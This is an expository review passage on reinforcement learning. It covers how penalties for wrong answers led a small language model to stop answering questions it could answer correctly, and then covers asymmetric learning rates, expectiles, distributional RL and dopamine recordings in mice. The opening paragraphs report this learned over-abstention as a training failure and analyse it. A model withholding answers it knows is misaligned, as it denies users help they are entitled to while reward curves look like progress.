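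Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained the model on a mix of easy and hard factual questions in which answering everything lost reward on average. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering. So the penalties on hard questions had suppressed answers to easy ones, because the same network parameters control the decision for both.

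Recovery is slow because the updates fade. If the model attempts an answer with probability $a$, the average change to the logit for answering is

$$\alpha\,a(1-a)\big[(1+c)\,p - c\big].$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is about 250 times smaller at $a = 0.001$ than at $a = 0.5$. The KL penalty, which should pull the model back towards its original behaviour, also contains this factor, so it fades too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number to zero, so the training curve looks like progress. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 updates.

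Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its penalty was only 1 and answering everything probably did not lose reward on its training data. Llama with documents started with a positive score, but Qwen2.5-7B without documents started at −17.4 and still answered a third of the CRAG questions after training. The models trained by He and colleagues also avoided collapse despite penalties of up to 9 early in training, perhaps because prompts with low thresholds kept them answering. A negative average score therefore doesn't always lead a model to refuse every question. Che and colleagues' model also had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse, and they did not test refusals in free text.

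One response is to reward abstaining only moderately. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that this cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Che and colleagues instead make the model answer every question during training and use a proper scoring rule to train its confidence. They apply a confidence threshold for abstaining only once the model is in use. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of easy questions, up from 47%.

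They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, the expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, so raising that chance from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01. With twice the weight on correctness, it adds 0.11.

### Poor estimates and different stakes

The threshold rule assumes that a model can estimate its own chance of being right. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model's estimate is 80%, but the true chance is 60%. The model answers because its estimate gives an expected reward of 0.2, but the true expected reward is −0.6.

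Estimates can be far off, as they are on SimpleQA, where He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model can answer only about 5% of the questions correctly. Averaged over the thresholds, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for a model trained only on correctness. It lost about half as many points overall as that model because it abstained more often, but its answers were hardly more reliable. A different penalty would not fix this, because the model has too little information about which of its answers are right.

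Even with perfect estimates, the penalty has to match how much a mistake harms the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Stating the confidence threshold in the prompt lets one model serve both cases, but users rarely state one. Giving a confidence with each answer avoids having to choose a threshold in advance, though some users will ignore a low-confidence warning.

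Classifying every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention is also crude. A biography can be accurate except for one date, and a model can hedge or ask what the user meant. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't set the size of the penalty. Any positive penalty is consistent with that ranking, whether the resulting confidence threshold for answering is 1% or 99%.

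## Dopamine neurons: unequal learning from good and bad surprises

The confidence threshold for answering came from comparing average scores, which, like expected return in general, don't account for risk. A certain reward of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 10 both have an expected return of 1, so an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them. Economists call such an agent risk-neutral. People and animals often prefer either the certain reward or the gamble, and a small change to the learning rule can give an agent either preference.

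### Two step sizes

In the usual temporal-difference update, an estimate moves by the same fraction of the error whether the error is positive or negative. Suppose that the fraction is $\alpha_+$ after a good surprise and $\alpha_-$ after a bad one. For a single reward $R$ with estimate $V$, the error is $\delta = R - V$ and the update is

$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases}\alpha_+\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0,\\ \alpha_-\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0.\end{cases}$$

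Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed this rule in 2002 as a form of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, according to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026).

In the gamble, a win gives an error of $10 - V$ one time in ten, and a loss gives an error of $-V$ the other nine times. The estimate stops drifting when the average step up equals the average step down:

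$$0.1\,\alpha_+(10 - V) = 0.9\,\alpha_- V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{10\,\alpha_+}{\alpha_+ + 9\,\alpha_-}.$$

With equal steps, $V$ settles at 1, the mean. If good surprises count three times as much as bad ones, $V$ settles at 2.5, and the agent prefers the gamble to a certain 1. If bad surprises count three times as much, $V$ settles at about 0.36, and the agent prefers the certain 1. Each outcome still moves $V$ up or down, but with small steps it stays close to these values.

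The resting value is an expectile of the reward, a statistic that Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. The mean is the number that minimises the average squared error. An expectile minimises the same average after errors above it get a weight of $\tau$ and errors below it get $1-\tau$, where

$$\tau = \frac{\alpha_+}{\alpha_+ + \alpha_-}.$$

The three cases above have $\tau$ = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25.

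Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, connect this to Faruk Gul's 1991 economic theory, in which people judge a gamble by how far its outcomes fall short of or exceed the gamble's own value. They show that a disappointment-averse person acts like someone who maximises an ordinary average but fears that the odds of a disappointing outcome are worse than they are. In the example, the true odds of losing are 9 to 1. Tripling them to 27 to 1 leaves a 1-in-28 chance of winning 10, which is worth 0.36 on average. The theory also lets us measure the asymmetry from choices. An agent that weights bad surprises three times as heavily as good ones values a 75% chance of 10 at 5, while a risk-neutral agent places that value on a 50% chance of 10.

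### A penalty can be a good surprise

The step size depends on the sign of the error, not the sign of the reward. If an agent expects a penalty of 5 and receives a penalty of 2, the error is +3, so it learns with $\alpha_+$. If it expects a reward of 6 and receives 4, the error is −2, so it learns with $\alpha_-$. A reward of 0 in the gamble is also a bad surprise, because the agent expected more.

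Using a larger step for bad surprises therefore differs from giving larger penalties, which changes the mean itself. It also differs from weighting a reasoning model's wrong answers more heavily, because that weight depends on the mark an answer receives, not on any prediction.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies every expectile by that number, and adding a constant to all rewards adds it to every expectile. In a one-step choice, neither change affects which option an agent prefers. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the gamble into a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 and the certain option into a loss of 1. An agent that weights bad surprises three times as heavily now values the gamble at −2.5, so it still prefers the certain option. An agent that maximises expected return would instead reverse any preference it had between the two.

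### Gambles in several stages

In longer tasks, the agent applies the unequal steps at every stage, and the effects accumulate. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of reaching a second stage, which gives 10 half the time, so the overall chance of 10 is still one in ten. With triple weight on bad surprises and no discounting, the second stage has a value of 2.5 and the starting state 0.19, about half of the 0.36 for the one-stage gamble. With equal steps, the starting value is 1 in both cases.

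The rule therefore doesn't generally learn the expectile of the total return. Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, optimise that quantity directly with a policy gradient that uses the total returns of complete episodes. In one of their examples, an agent with two steps left chooses between an action with an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one with an average reward of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The steadier action is better once bad surprises count about 3.3 times as much as good ones. On simulated robots, their method had a lower variance and a higher average reward than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Since REINFORCE already optimises the average, the higher average probably reflects easier training.

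Risk-sensitive rules also describe human learning better than the standard rule in at least one experiment. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied a curved function to the temporal-difference error, so that attitudes to risk could differ between gains and losses. The resulting Q-learning model fitted people's choices significantly better than ordinary Q-learning. Its temporal-difference errors also correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine.

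### Learning the whole range of returns

An agent can also keep many estimates of the same return, each with its own pair of step sizes. The table shows where five such estimates settle for three options that all have a mean of 1.

| $\tau$ | Certain 1 | Even chance of 0 or 2 | One-in-ten chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
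| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The options have the same value in the middle row but different values in the other rows. As *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains, the full set of expectiles uniquely determines the distribution. Learning the distribution of returns instead of only its mean is called distributional reinforcement learning.

Such an agent can still be risk-neutral if it learns all the rows but chooses actions by the one with $\tau = 0.5$. The other estimates then affect its choices only by changing what its network learns. A network that predicts only means need not distinguish two states with the same mean but different distributions. One that predicts distributions must learn features that separate them, and those features may be useful later.

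*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that distributional methods can at least double the performance of deep learning systems. Its Atari agent had 200 value predictors per action and trained them with a rule similar to the one for learning quantiles, which generalise the median as expectiles generalise the mean. For the one-in-ten gamble, 180 of 200 evenly spaced quantiles would be 0 and the other 20 would be 10, so their average is again 1.

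Expectiles need more care in tasks with several steps. Suppose a state always leads, without reward or discounting, to the even chance of 0 or 2. Its expectiles at 0.1 and 0.9 should also be 0.2 and 1.8. If the agent treats those two numbers as equally likely outcomes, it learns 0.36 and 1.64 instead, and the range shrinks again with every step further back. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports this collapse in practice. Its remedy is to find a set of possible outcomes that fits the expectiles, then use those outcomes to update earlier states.

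### Recordings from mice

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area fire faster than usual when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse. In the standard theory, they all transmit the same temporal-difference error, measured from a single prediction of the mean. Dabney and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' recordings to test whether different neurons use different predictions.

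In one task, six mice received one of seven volumes of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. The average volume was 5.6 microlitres. Each neuron has a reversal point, the volume at which its response changes from a decrease to an increase in firing. If the reward were simply the volume, a neuron with $\tau = 0.25$ should reverse at about 3.2 microlitres and one with $\tau = 0.75$ at about 9.0. A reward of 5 microlitres would then be a good surprise for the pessimistic neuron and a bad surprise for the optimistic one.

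The recordings showed this pattern. In response to 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Reversal points estimated from half of the trials correlated at 0.58 with those from the other half, so measurement noise cannot explain the spread. In the mouse with the most recorded cells, 6 of 16 neurons responded above baseline and 5 below.

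In the other task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 had a response to the 50% odour that was closer to their response to the 90% odour, and 9 had one that was closer to their response to the 10% odour. Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in total. If the mice were simply averse to risk, every neuron's response to the 50% odour should have shifted in the same direction.

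Different reversal points alone do not establish the theory, because neurons that all use the same prediction can appear to have different ones if the analysis mishandles their unequal responses. Distributional learning also predicts that neurons which respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should reverse at larger rewards. Dabney and colleagues measured both slopes for each neuron and found that this asymmetry correlated strongly with the reversal point, as predicted. Fitting straight lines to curved responses can create a false correlation, but the result held when they fitted curves instead.

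The positive side's share of the total slope, which corresponds to $\tau$, averaged 0.48 across neurons. The recordings therefore show no general tendency to learn more from bad surprises, though some neurons were optimistic and others pessimistic.

Finally, they treated each neuron's reversal point and asymmetry as one expectile and searched for the reward distribution that best fitted the whole set. The result reproduced several peaks of the true distribution of water volumes, whereas the same procedure failed on simulated neurons that all learned the mean. This is impressive for 40 cells, although the researchers pooled them across six animals and recorded most in different sessions. A mouse's expectations could change between sessions, which might explain why the cells differed. But licking before the reward did not account for the differences, and four neurons recorded at the same time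 in one mouse also differed.

### Optimistic and pessimistic cells in the striatum

Dopamine carries the prediction error, so the learned predictions should be elsewhere. In February 2025, Adam Lowet and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that looked for them in the ventral striatum. Caruso reports in *How the Brain Balances Risk and Reward in Making Decisions*, an article from Harvard Medical School, that the team taught mice to associate odours with different ranges of reward and recorded neural activity and licking. They identified an optimistic group of cells that contributes to learning about rewards above expectation, and a pessimistic group linked to rewards below it. When they silenced the optimistic cells, mice behaved as if they expected less reward. Silencing the pessimistic cells had the opposite effect.

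These groups correspond to cells with D1 and D2 dopamine receptors. In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) model them with the same ratios as in the gamble. D1 values are updated three times as fast after good surprises as after bad ones, and D2 values three times as fast after bad surprises as after good ones. If each group has its own error signal, the value of a one-in-ten chance of 10 settles at 2.5 for D1 and 0.36 for D2.

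If the groups share one error, calculated from the sum of their values, the sum settles at the mean of 1. But every surprise, good or bad, widens the gap between the groups. With Kato and Morita's learning rates of 0.15 and 0.05, D1 values then rise by an average of 0.09 per trial and D2 values fall by the same amount. Kato and Morita prevent this continual widening by letting all values decay slightly at every step. The gap then depends on the average size of the surprises, so the two groups together represent the mean and spread of the reward but not the full shape of its distribution.

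*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* describes an earlier proposal that the D1 and D2 pathways learn just these two quantities. Another reason to have opposing pathways, given in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, is that dopamine can strengthen whichever pathway better suits the current task, which helps when rewards are rare. Under either account, silencing the D1 cells should also make a mouse act as if it expected less reward. The silencing results therefore show that the two groups push behaviour in opposite directions, but the case for a full distribution depends on the recordings.

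### Other explanations of the dopamine signal

Some researchers accept that neurons differ but question the origin of the differences. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that unequal responses can arise if each neuron scales rewards relative to a reference level and this scaling varies between neurons. This is compatible with distributional learning because it explains how neurons could acquire the asymmetries the theory relies on.

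A more serious challenge is that the dopamine signal may contain more than errors about reward. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that dopamine neurons also encode aspects of the animal's behaviour, and that different populations carry different mixtures of this information. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites recent single-neuron recordings in which part of the supposed learning signal may instead reflect the regulation of ongoing behaviour. If neurons differ in how strongly they respond to movement, that could explain some of the apparent optimism and pessimism. It is less clear why such differences would produce the correlation between slopes and reversal points.

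Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports an experiment that replaced water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in mice. The results support the standard model, in which dopamine carries prediction errors. The distributional theory makes the same assumption, so the results do not favour either theory over the other.

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* also found evidence for a distributional code in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates, where neurons had different reversal points. A neuron's degree of optimism carried over between two sets of pictures with the same values, so the neurons were not just responding to particular pictures.

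*Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) conjectures that depression involves a loss of activity in the optimistic dopamine neurons. In the simplest version, losing these neurons (the lower rows of the table) would reduce the apparent value of both gambles but not of the certain 1, because all the estimates of it agree. Nobody has yet tested the central prediction, that depressed people have fewer active optimistic neurons.

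### Artificial agents with equal steps

The mouse recordings show that taking unequal steps after good and bad surprises is biologically plausible, but a programmer still has to build this into an artificial agent. None of these experiments shows that an ordinary agent learns more from bad surprises than from good ones. If the step size is the same for both, a table of estimates settles at the mean, whether the rewards are positive or negative.

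Some programmers weight good and bad surprises unequally for reasons unrelated to risk. Patel and colleagues describe implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed records, which uses an expectile close to the top of the range to estimate the value of the best recorded action. If the records contain two actions equally often, with values of 0 and 5, the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is 4.5. The agent gets close to the maximum without judging actions that aren't in the records, and its objective is still the expected return.

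An agent whose steps are equal for good and bad surprises can still look averse to risk because of sticking, which Koenig described in mazes with uncertain outcomes. If it values both options at 1 and loses the gamble on its first try, it may take the certain 1 from then on. Forcing it to keep trying both options would show whether it is averse to risk or has just stopped exploring.
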